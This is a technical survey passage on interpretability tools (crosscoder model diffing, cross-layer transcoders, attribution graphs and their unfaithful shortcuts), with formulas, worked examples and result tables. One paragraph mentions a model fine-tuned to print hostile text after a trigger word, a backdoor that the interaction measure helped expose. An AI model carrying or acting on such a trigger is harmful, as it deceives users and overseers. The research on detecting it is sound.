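In a preliminary 2025 note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced this with artificial data in which they knew the true features. When the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, exclusive latents were active more often. Their explanation is that a shared latent incurs twice the sparsity penalty but also reduces the error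 in two models, so a useful latent is worth twice as much if it is shared. An exclusive latent must therefore respond to more inputs to be worth including. By the same reasoning, a feature present at only one of eight layers would be at a still greater disadvantage, although nobody seems to have tested this. As a remedy, the researchers forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared and gave them a much lower sparsity penalty. The remaining exclusive latents were then active less often and easier to interpret.

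The penalty can misattribute a latent in two ways, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. In complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model, and the penalty reduces the base decoder vector to zero, so the concept appears in the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. Because the penalty sums the norms, it is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive latents with the same decoder vectors, so training does not favor the shared latent.

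To detect both problems, they took each latent that seemed exclusive to the fine-tuned model and calculated the scaling of its decoder vector that best fits the base model's activations. They also fitted the vector to the crosscoder's reconstruction of those activations and to the reconstruction error, to tell decoupling from shrinkage. Of 3,176 latents in a Gemma 2 2B crosscoder that looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model, most failed at least one test. They found similar effects in the independently trained crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*.

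With BatchTopK in place of the penalty, most exclusive latents passed the tests. Minder and colleagues also added latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the fine-tuned model on the result, and measured how much this closed the gap to the fine-tuned model's normal predictions. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the most lopsided decoder norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, decoder norms did not identify the important latents. With all latents included, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap, so the penalty affected how the crosscoder attributed the differences but not how much of them it captured.

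Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK and still found that decoder norms revealed little about which layers a latent reads. BatchTopK also does not guarantee accurate attribution between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that decoder norms in standard crosscoders are almost never exactly zero, so it reserves some latents for each model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the standard objective finds too much shared structure when the two models' activations differ greatly.

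*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, trains a "null" crosscoder as a control, because decoder norms can exaggerate how specific a latent is. A similar control for functional coherence, a crosscoder trained on eight copies of the same layer's activations, could improve the evidence about layers. Every feature would be present equally in all eight inputs, so any score below 8 would come from the encoder reading some copies more than others.

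The other method measures effects on the model's output. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on snapshots of a model from different stages of training. They estimated how much removing a latent at each snapshot would harm the model's choice of the correct verb form, and calculated each snapshot's share of the total effect. For a latent that responds to "man", the shares were 0.52 after a billion training tokens, 0.01 after four billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. A similar measure for layers would show where the network uses a feature, which decoder norms and functional coherence cannot show. It would be harder to interpret than the measure for snapshots, because removing a feature at layer 5 also changes what layers 6 and 7 receive, whereas snapshots are separate networks.

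### Interactions between latents

Even a latent that reads from many layers may not explain what the network does next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* studies this question using compact proofs. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves that it reaches a given loss, but that is the longest possible proof. A good understanding of the model should allow a shorter proof with a bound nearly as tight. The paper tries to build such a proof from a crosscoder, and one of the proof's error terms became a measure of interaction between features.

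The term arises at MLP neurons. At each neuron $k$ and on each token, the proof keeps only the latent $i$ that supplies the largest input and treats every other active latent $j$ as a source of error:

$$I_k(i,j) \;\propto\; \|w_{\mathrm{out},k}\| \;\big|z_j\,(w_{\mathrm{in},k} \cdot d_j)\big|,$$

where $w_{\mathrm{in},k}$ and $w_{\mathrm{out},k}$ are the neuron's input and output weights and $d_j$ is the latent's decoder vector at the point the neuron reads. Suppose three latents supply inputs of 3, −2 and 1, the bias is zero and the output weights have length 1. The neuron's output is 2, while the strongest latent alone would give 3, so ignoring the others causes an error of 1. The measure counts 2 + 1 = 3, because it ignores the fact that the weaker inputs partly cancel. It is therefore an upper limit on the error.

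A stronger training penalty on the weaker inputs raised the strongest latent's share above 60%. The share reached 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error, and 92% with about 25% more. The reconstructions also became less useful to the model. At the 80% setting, those in the middle layer recovered only about half as much of the model's loss as they did without the penalty. The penalty did not make latents harder to interpret. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the latents and used them to predict which examples would activate each latent, and it did about equally well with and without the penalty.

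The researchers checked the measure in several ways. It broadly agreed with Shapley-Taylor indices, an established measure of interaction that takes much more computation. They also grouped the 1,536 latents into 73 clusters by how strongly they interacted. Given descriptions of some latents in a cluster, GPT-4o picked out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a model that others had fine-tuned to print hostile text after a trigger word, the trigger and some of the hostile tokens had unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no such text.

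The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction was similar across Pythia models spanning three orders of magnitude in size, but most of the other results come from a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The measure covers only MLPs, though the researchers have a preliminary version for attention and none yet for layer normalisation. They did not measure functional coherence, and Demou and colleagues did not measure interactions, so it is unknown whether latents that read more layers also make the next layer's computation simpler to describe.

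## Cross-layer transcoders and shorter circuits

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, just before the MLP, and helps predict the output of that MLP and of every later one. Unlike a crosscoder, a CLT has no combined encoder. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs to trace how a model arrives at a particular answer. Their main argument for the design is that when one latent can write to many layers, a researcher tracing the connections between latents has fewer steps to follow from the prompt to the output.

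### One encoder and many decoders

A CLT has a separate set of latents for every layer of the model. If $m_\ell$ is the input of the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $y_\ell$ is its output, the latents at that layer and the predicted output are

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, m_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z_k.$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for each latent in training, and replaces it with zero otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.6 gives 0.6. A ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would also set inputs up to 0.5 to zero, but it would reduce 0.6 to 0.1.

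If the sum kept only the term $k = \ell$, the CLT would be a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs). A CLT can therefore reproduce any set of PLTs with the same number of latents, by setting its other decoders to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y_\ell - y_\ell\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|d_i^{\ell}\|\; z_{\ell,i}\big),$$

where $d_i^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ into one long vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researcher chooses.

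The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active latents. With $c = 1$, a latent that writes with a total strength of 3 adds 0.995 to the sum, and one that writes twice as strongly adds almost 1, so the penalty shrinks strong latents very little. As with crosscoders, the penalty uses the norm of the joined vector, so a latent that writes to further layers adds little to it. One latent that writes with strength 1 to seven layers has a joined norm of about 2.6 and adds 0.99, while seven latents that each write with strength 1 to one layer add 7 × 0.76 = 5.3.

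The loss thus rewards latents that span layers. It also rewards placing them early, since a latent can help predict MLP outputs only at its own layer and later ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports signs of this in CLTs trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model. The CLTs were allowed 360 active latents per token, which training divided among the layers. Layer 3 received 13.8, although its MLP output is easy to predict, while layer 36 received 0.9 because latents from earlier layers already predicted part of its MLP output. The layer at which a CLT places a latent is therefore only weak evidence of where the network first computes the feature.

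Ameisen and colleagues found that some latents contribute mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly through the last layer, and most fall in between. Crosscoders show a similar range of spans. But penalizing the joined norm encourages wide spans here, so the profiles are weaker evidence about the network than they would be under a penalty that sums the norms.

### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest CLT for the research model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and averaged 88 active latents per token. The largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7% and averaged 235 active latents.

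A stricter test is to run a replacement model, in which attention works as usual but the CLT's predictions replace every MLP output. Errors can compound in this model, because latents at later layers read a stream distorted by the predictions at earlier layers. With the 10-million-latent CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched that of the research model on 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the research model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes easy tokens, on which agreement would probably be higher, and tokens that the research model gets wrong, on which agreement would probably be lower, so the 50% is not an estimate for ordinary text.

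PLTs with the same total number of latents agreed with the model less often. The researchers also tested the model's own neurons, setting activations below a threshold to zero because strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. Both kinds of transcoder scored much better than these thresholded neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability, and CLTs beat PLTs on all three.

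An error on half the prompts is too much for a study of one particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues use a corrected version, the local replacement model. For a given prompt, they record the original model's attention patterns and the numbers its layer normalisation divides by, and hold both constant. At each token and layer, they also add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. The corrected model then reproduces every activation and output on that prompt exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the CLT has found the network's own mechanism. The correction is meant to simplify the remaining computation. It leaves the latents' thresholds as the only nonlinear steps, so researchers can calculate each latent's effect on another.

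### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents at each token, the token embeddings, the error corrections and the most likely output tokens. If latent $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and latent $t$ at a later layer $\ell_t$ are active on the same token, the direct contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ through the residual stream is

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_s^{\,\ell} \cdot e_t,$$

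where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes to the MLP output at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The formula extends the one for PLTs, which has a single dot product, to a sum over all the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads the stream.

Suppose a latent at layer 1 has an activation of 2, and its decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3 have dot products of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the encoder of a latent at layer 4. The edge between the two latents has a weight of 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 2. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) latent with the same vector at layer 1 would contribute only 2 × 0.5 = 1. The rest would have to come from other latents at layers 2 and 3, each of which would need its own explanation.

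Contributions can also pass between tokens, because attention heads copy parts of the stream between positions. With the attention patterns fixed, this copying is linear, and the full formula sums the contributions from every route through attention heads and residual connections. The edges into each latent sum exactly to its value before the threshold is applied. The graph does not explain why a head attended to one token instead of another, although Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring latents, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that also represent attention with sparse units.

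As with PLTs, leaving $z_s$ out of the formula gives a weight between two latents that is the same for every prompt. But millions of latents share one residual stream, and many of them overlap by accident. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, many joined latents that were never active on the same token, so the connection had probably never influenced anything. They corrected for this by multiplying each weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how often and how strongly the two latents occur together:

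$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

After the correction, many more of the top connections made sense, but some tiny weights also became important. This suggests that the ranking depends a good deal on co-occurrence as well as on the CLT's weights.

Graphs for single prompts are large as well. With around a hundred active latents per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune them. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, $A^2$ gives the influence that travels along two edges, $A^3$ the influence along three, and the total is

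$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, a stricter one left 27, and a looser one left 236. To read most graphs, the researchers still had to group latents by hand into "supernodes", such as one made of three latents for the word "digital" in different contexts.

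### Comparing the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLT and PLT graphs on three measures. Path length is the average number of edges between the prompt's tokens and the output, weighted by influence. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from latents or tokens instead of error corrections, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the tokens instead of error corrections.

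| Measure | CLT | PLTs | What the figures describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | 50% | Lower | Average over filtered prompts |
| Path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | One prompt, an analogy about capital cities |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | One prompt, which ends in "telephone" |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | The same "telephone" prompt |

Both dictionaries had 10 million latents. The last three rows give scores for example graphs, which the researchers linked to show what high and low scores look like. The paper plots averages over 260 prompts but doesn't tabulate them. The researchers report that, on those averages, moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the two scores more than any other change of method, and that adding latents helped less and less.

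Errors accumulating along a path can explain why the completeness scores are almost equal while the replacement scores are far apart. Suppose a graph is a single chain of $n$ edges from a token to the output, and each node gets a share $p$ of its input from the previous node and the rest from an error correction. The completeness score is $p$ whatever the length of the chain, but the replacement score is $p^n$ because the influence has to get through every step. With the figures from the table, $p^n$ is $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$ for the PLTs, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37.

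The match may be partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt and real graphs branch. But it suggests that the CLT's latents do not explain each step much better than the PLTs' latents do. The CLT's higher replacement score seems to come from having fewer steps at which unexplained input can enter. A higher score is useful for tracing an output back to the prompt, but a dictionary that wrongly skipped a step the network takes would raise the score in the same way.

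### From Copenhagen to Denmark

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives shorter paths because its Copenhagen latents at layer 1 replace the chain of seven latents in the per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

An MLP has a reason to write "Copenhagen" into a residual stream that already contains it. The stream's norm grows roughly exponentially with depth in many models, including the 18-layer one. After layer normalisation, a feature whose norm stays constant therefore makes up less and less of what later layers receive. If the stream's norm grows by 20% per layer, the feature's share falls to about a third after six layers. Heimersheim and Turner, who observed this growth in GPT-2 and other models, conjectured that it makes room for new information, because a layer can drown out old content without erasing it. A network that needs the old content later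 must therefore keep amplifying it.

A PLT predicts the output of a single MLP, so a separate latent has to account for each amplification. A single CLT latent can supply them all through its decoder vectors for later layers. The resulting path is shorter and less fragile. Suppose the PLT at each layer has a 95% chance of having learned a usable Copenhagen latent. All seven are then present only 70% of the time, and when one is missing, the path ends in an error correction. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking".

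In the PLT graph, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other at successive layers. This exchange can't appear in the CLT graph because the latents at layer 1 supply all the later additions of "Copenhagen", so there is no later Copenhagen latent for a Denmark latent to activate. The researchers acknowledge that if the network itself contains the exchange, the CLT misrepresents it. PLTs are also approximations, so their graph alone does not prove that the network contains the exchange.

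Researchers could get part of the same simplification from PLTs by grouping the latents after training. Grouping the Copenhagen latents and the Denmark latents separately would give two nodes with arrows in both directions, which is nearly as short as the CLT's description and keeps the exchange visible. However, grouping takes manual work, since no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried worked well enough, and it does not repair the broken chains.

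### What the extra decoders cost

A PLT latent has one encoder vector and one decoder vector. In a CLT for $L$ layers, a latent has one encoder vector and an average of $(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors, so a CLT has $(L+3)/4$ times as many parameters as a PLT with the same number of latents. This ratio is 5 for the research model, which has 17 layers with an MLP, and almost 10 for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers.

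In the comparison with 10 million latents each, the CLT had about five times as many parameters as the PLT. Ameisen and colleagues report that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. Each CLT latent takes more compute, but a CLT needs far fewer latents to reach a given quality. The equal-compute result is weaker than the table of scores suggests, but it is a fairer basis for choosing between the two.

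Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on one Nvidia H100 processor would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 2 million latents and a billion tokens, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens. When a CLT is spread over many processors, it also sends more data between them, by a factor equal to the number of layers, $L$. Sparse kernels, which decode only the active latents, could in principle reduce the computation by a factor of up to $L/2$, but Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented them.

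Zhuo and colleagues kept the number of active latents per token fixed, which makes it straightforward to skip the inactive ones, and each training step became 2.9 times faster. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) switches to sparse decoding partway through training, once few enough latents are active. Draye, Palit and colleagues used their open-source library to train a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 latents at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, on 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Storing the activations in a compressed format reduced them from about 20 terabytes to about 4, but the rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5% into the training data.

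### Results from other groups

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, provides the most direct check on whether CLTs outperform PLTs with equal resources. The researchers trained both on GPT-2 small, giving the PLTs four times as many latents so that the number of parameters was about the same. Across 260 prompts, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, though the researchers describe PLTs as "not dramatically worse". The comparison covers only graphs with at most a few hundred active latents per token. Some of the researchers had also worked on the original CLTs, so the check is not fully independent.

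The joint review also tested skip transcoders, which need less compute than CLTs. A skip transcoder is a PLT with an added linear map from the MLP's input to its output, and the sparsity penalty ignores this map. A latent at layer 3 then affects the predicted outputs of later layers through their linear maps, as if it had decoder vectors there. If the CLT's advantage came only from relaying features linearly, skip transcoders should have captured much of it. On GPT-2, they reconstructed MLP outputs better than ordinary PLTs but had no better replacement scores. On Llama, they gave some improvement, though less than CLTs did. The researchers suspect that the linear maps also carry errors forward from earlier layers. Versions of the CLT that share decoder weights between layers also didn't beat the full design.

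Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee better graphs. Fine-tuning transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's left the replacement score unchanged. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score itself and found training unstable.

Groups working on larger models have mostly compared CLTs with other CLTs. For GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, in line with earlier implementations. They ran no PLTs, so these numbers show that others can build working CLTs but do not show how much the cross-layer decoders add. The same is true of the Qwen3-8B experiment, where the choice of training recipe made a large difference:

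| CLT variant | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Latents that never activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a sparsity penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| Fixed number of latents at each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| Fixed total, divided by training | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

The last row is Zhuo and colleagues' own method, which also produced more complete circuits than the alternatives. It shifted latents towards the middle layers, where a fixed ten latents per layer left more than 40% of the variance unexplained, but it did slightly worse in the last nine layers. The first row used a penalty that aims for a target number of active latents, rather than the tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues. The joint review found JumpReLU the best choice for CLTs on GPT-2, but warned that poor settings can leave many latents inactive. A weak CLT, or a narrow gap between CLTs and PLTs,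 may therefore reflect the tuning.

Researchers can also check whether CLTs recover a mechanism that is already understood. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years below the starting year and promote those above it. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 latents on the model, and the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 59% of the time. Goodfire then plotted how strongly the most influential latents promote each possible ending for each starting year.

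The CLT yielded relevant latents without the custom experiments of the earlier study, but they described the mechanism less neatly. Two of the strongest promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Another contributed only when that year was between 6 and 14, and a fourth only when it was 11. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, and its strongest activations on ordinary text came in contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". One promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

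Shorter paths did not make this circuit simpler to describe, though part of the fragmentation may come from the method. Goodfire chose the latents using a single prompt that starts from 11, which favours latents specialised for that number. The plots also show each latent in isolation and sum its decoder vectors for all later layers, as if it wrote them all at once. Averaging over many starting years, as the 2023 study did, might give a cleaner picture. PLTs trained on the same model would be needed to tell whether cross-layer decoders contributed to the fragmentation.

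CLTs lose their advantage in the one published comparison on images. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of transcoder on CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer transformer that treats each patch of an image as a token and adds one token to collect information for classifying the whole image. They replaced MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions and measured the percentage of images the model classified correctly.

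| MLPs replaced | Dictionary | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| All layers, classification token only | PLTs | 61.40 | 43.22 | 80.46 |
| | CLT | 61.74 | 43.36 | 80.86 |
| Last five layers, all tokens | PLTs | 61.10 | 42.96 | 80.02 |
| | CLT | 62.08 | 43.10 | 80.44 |
| All layers, all tokens | PLTs | 53.89 | 39.54 | 70.10 |
| | CLT | 51.12 | 39.12 | 68.90 |

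The differences are small, and the CLT does worse in the hardest test, where it replaces every MLP at every token. Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much of the predicted MLP output at each layer came from latents at earlier layers. For image patches, most of it came from latents at the same layer, so a CLT has little to gain from decoding to later layers. For the classification token, it came from latents at many layers, and the CLT did slightly better. The early decoders may even do harm when the CLT replaces everything, because a latent that misfires at layer 1 distorts the predictions at all twelve layers.

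The large number of active latents may also explain the near-tie. Both dictionaries in the image experiment could use 128 latents at each of 12 layers, or 1,536 per token, compared with an average of 88 for the largest CLT on the 18-layer language model. With so many, PLTs can represent the same feature again at every layer, so the main advantage of a CLT, avoiding this repetition, matters little. The joint review's result for GPT-2 applies to much sparser dictionaries. Classification accuracy also doesn't measure path length, so the experiment doesn't show whether a CLT would give shorter graphs for images as it does for text.

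## When a cross-layer latent skips a step the model takes

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the path from prompt to output because its early latents can predict what later MLPs write. This is harmless when the later MLPs only amplify something already in the residual stream. But if a later MLP computes something new from an intermediate feature, an early latent that predicts its output directly leaves out that step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and three co-authors, shows that a CLT can skip such a step while reconstructing every activation perfectly.

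### A Boolean network with two steps

The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew how it worked. It has four inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. It consists of two MLPs with residual connections and no attention. The first MLP has four neurons and the second has one:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

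$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The neuron $e$ is 1 when $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, and 0 otherwise. The neuron $f$ is 1 in the reverse case, and $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The sum $e+f+g+h$ therefore counts how many of the two XORs are true, and $i$ is 1 only when both are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

There are only 16 possible inputs, four of which make the expression true. The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16, and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for comparison. Both reconstructed the two MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT for the second MLP read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its latents were active only when both XORs were true, as in the real network. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active latents at the second layer. Eight latents at the first layer produced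 the outputs of both MLPs, with about two active on each input. Four of them each responded to one of the inputs that make the expression true, and set every output, including $i$. The other four responded when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate values.

The CLT needs four latents for the true inputs because of what Ameisen and colleagues call the parallelogram constraint, which they noticed while studying how a model adds numbers. A latent compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Swapping the values of $a$ between two true inputs (or of $c$, if they have the same $a$) produces two false inputs whose weighted sums have the same total as before. A latent that is active on both true inputs must therefore also be active on at least one of the false ones. This means a latent that is active only on true inputs can cover just one of them, so the CLT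 ends up with a lookup table.

On the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, for example, $e$ and $g$ are both 1, so $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$. Removing $e$ from the second MLP's input changes $i$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$. Someone relying on the CLT would expect $i$ to stay at 1, because the CLT computes $i$ directly from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Lange and colleagues cut the connection between the two MLPs and confirmed that this breaks the network, so the layers form a multi-step circuit rather than computing one feature in cross-layer superposition.

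Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged that a CLT with no reconstruction error could still use the wrong mechanism. They hoped that training on varied data and requiring the CLT to match activations at every layer would reduce the risk. In the Boolean network, the training data contained every possible input and the CLT matched the output of both MLPs, yet its mechanism was wrong.

### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

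Online commenters on the study questioned how much this matters. One argued that a replacement model's unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1.

Two invented latents show what such a test could reveal. Let $a = 1.4$, $b = -1.4$ and $c = d = 1$. The network computes $e = 1.8$ and so writes $i = 0.8$. A first-layer latent for the true input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ could compute $a-b+c-d$, which is 4 on that input and at most 2 on the other 15, with a threshold of 3. Here the sum is only 2.8, so the latent is inactive. Its counterparts for the other three true inputs are inactive too, so the lookup table gives $i = 0$. A PLT latent at the second layer could read $e+f+g+h$ with a threshold of 1.5 and write half its activation. It would give 0.9, much closer to the network's 0.8. Other thresholds are possible,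 and the study does not report such a test.

Lange welcomed the suggestion but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than generalisation. Two networks could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly but work differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The reader replied that definitions could differ, but that wrong predictions were the reason to care. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Two circuits that always give the same outputs are equally good for predicting a model's behaviour, but not for finding out whether the model really worked through a calculation. The cutting experiment matters on either view, because the CLT's circuit wrongly predicts the effect of an intervention.

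Another reader pointed out that a single MLP can compute the whole expression, so a one-layer CLT might be a good account of it. Lange answered that no one-layer account can be faithful here because the real circuit has two steps, and a CLT is supposed to show researchers how the model solved the task. This answer is sound for the Boolean network but harder to apply to a language model, where nobody knows in advance how many steps the model takes.

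### Why training favours the shortcut

Lange and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty encourages shortcuts, because the joined norm and the tanh function make the penalty rise only slightly when an active latent writes to further layers. One possible pressure against shortcuts is that shallow networks can approximate deep ones but usually need many more units to do so.

Suppose a first-layer latent in the Boolean network is active on one true input with a strength of 1, with $c = 1$ in the tanh penalty and without the rescaling of activations used in training. If the latent writes $e$ and $g$, its decoder norm is 1.41 and it adds $\tanh(1.41) = 0.89$ to the penalty. If it also writes $i$, the norm rises to 1.73 and the penalty to 0.94. A second-layer latent for $i$ would add $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. Skipping the second step adds 0.05 to the penalty for each true input, and keeping it adds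 0.76. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the loss is lower for the one that skips a step the model takes.

This advantage depends on having enough latents for the lookup table. With two pairs of inputs, there are four true cases. If the network checked ten pairs instead, it would need 20 neurons in the first MLP and one in the second, but a lookup table would need 1,024 latents. With 20 pairs, the table would need more than a million. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible in realistic settings, which would force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate steps. But a language model's inputs are far from uniform, and a CLT only has to handle the combinations that are common in its training data, so a table for those may be feasible.

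### Signs of depth collapse in language models

If the argument is right, CLTs for real models should shift computation from later layers to early ones, an effect that Lange and colleagues call depth collapse. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and a target L0 of about 12 to 15 active latents per layer. They summed the loss over all layers for the PLTs too, so any unevenness in L0 caused by the activations themselves should have appeared in both. The CLT's L0 at the first layer was often more than three times its L0 at later layers, while the PLTs had a similar L0 at every layer.

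Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version in Qwen3-8B-Base. The number of active latents in their CLTs peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, in the middle of the network, rather than in the first layer. Between layers 5 and 27, it tracked how hard each layer was to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.85. A CLT with a JumpReLU activation showed the same pattern but varied more, from 1.35 active latents in one layer to 28.5 in another. They attribute the surplus of latents in the early layers, which are easy to reconstruct, to the effect Lange and colleagues describe, in which extra decoders add little to the sparsity penalty.

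An uneven L0 across layers is weak evidence that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skips steps, because a CLT that works as intended should also have fewer late latents. Replacing seven Copenhagen latents with a few at layer 1 lowers the L0 of later layers whether or not the network computed anything in between. Lange and colleagues accept that, in a CLT, a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look the same as a shortcut past layers 1 to 9.

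The same problem affects their second measurement. They built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised text, handwritten prompts and random sentences from the internet. They used a CLT trained by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, and the Gemma Scope PLTs. For each layer, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely output token from latents at that layer or earlier. With PLTs, this total grew roughly linearly with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

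But this measure assigns each contribution to the layer where the latent reads the residual stream. A latent at layer 1 that helps predict the MLP output at layer 20 counts as a layer 1 contribution, even if most of its effect arrives at layer 20. A CLT that only merged amplification chains would therefore also have a steep curve. Other researchers had trained the two dictionaries separately, so differences in training may also have affected the result.

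### The MIT licence

The researchers also found a case where the two kinds of transcoder lead to different explanations. The MIT licence, a short text included with much open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorised it and predicts "sell" after "or" with a probability near 100%.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents at "or" combine to produce this answer. One group promotes forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, like "edit", "build" and "install". The first group gets its input from latents for the "and/or" construction and for software licences, with some direct input from words in the licence. According to this graph, the model uses its ordinary grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text.

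The CLT graph also contains latents that promote forms of "sell" and one that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. These latents receive most of their input directly from latents at layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active almost all the time. The researchers found no counterpart to the latents for lists of verbs. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model recites the licence from a lookup table.

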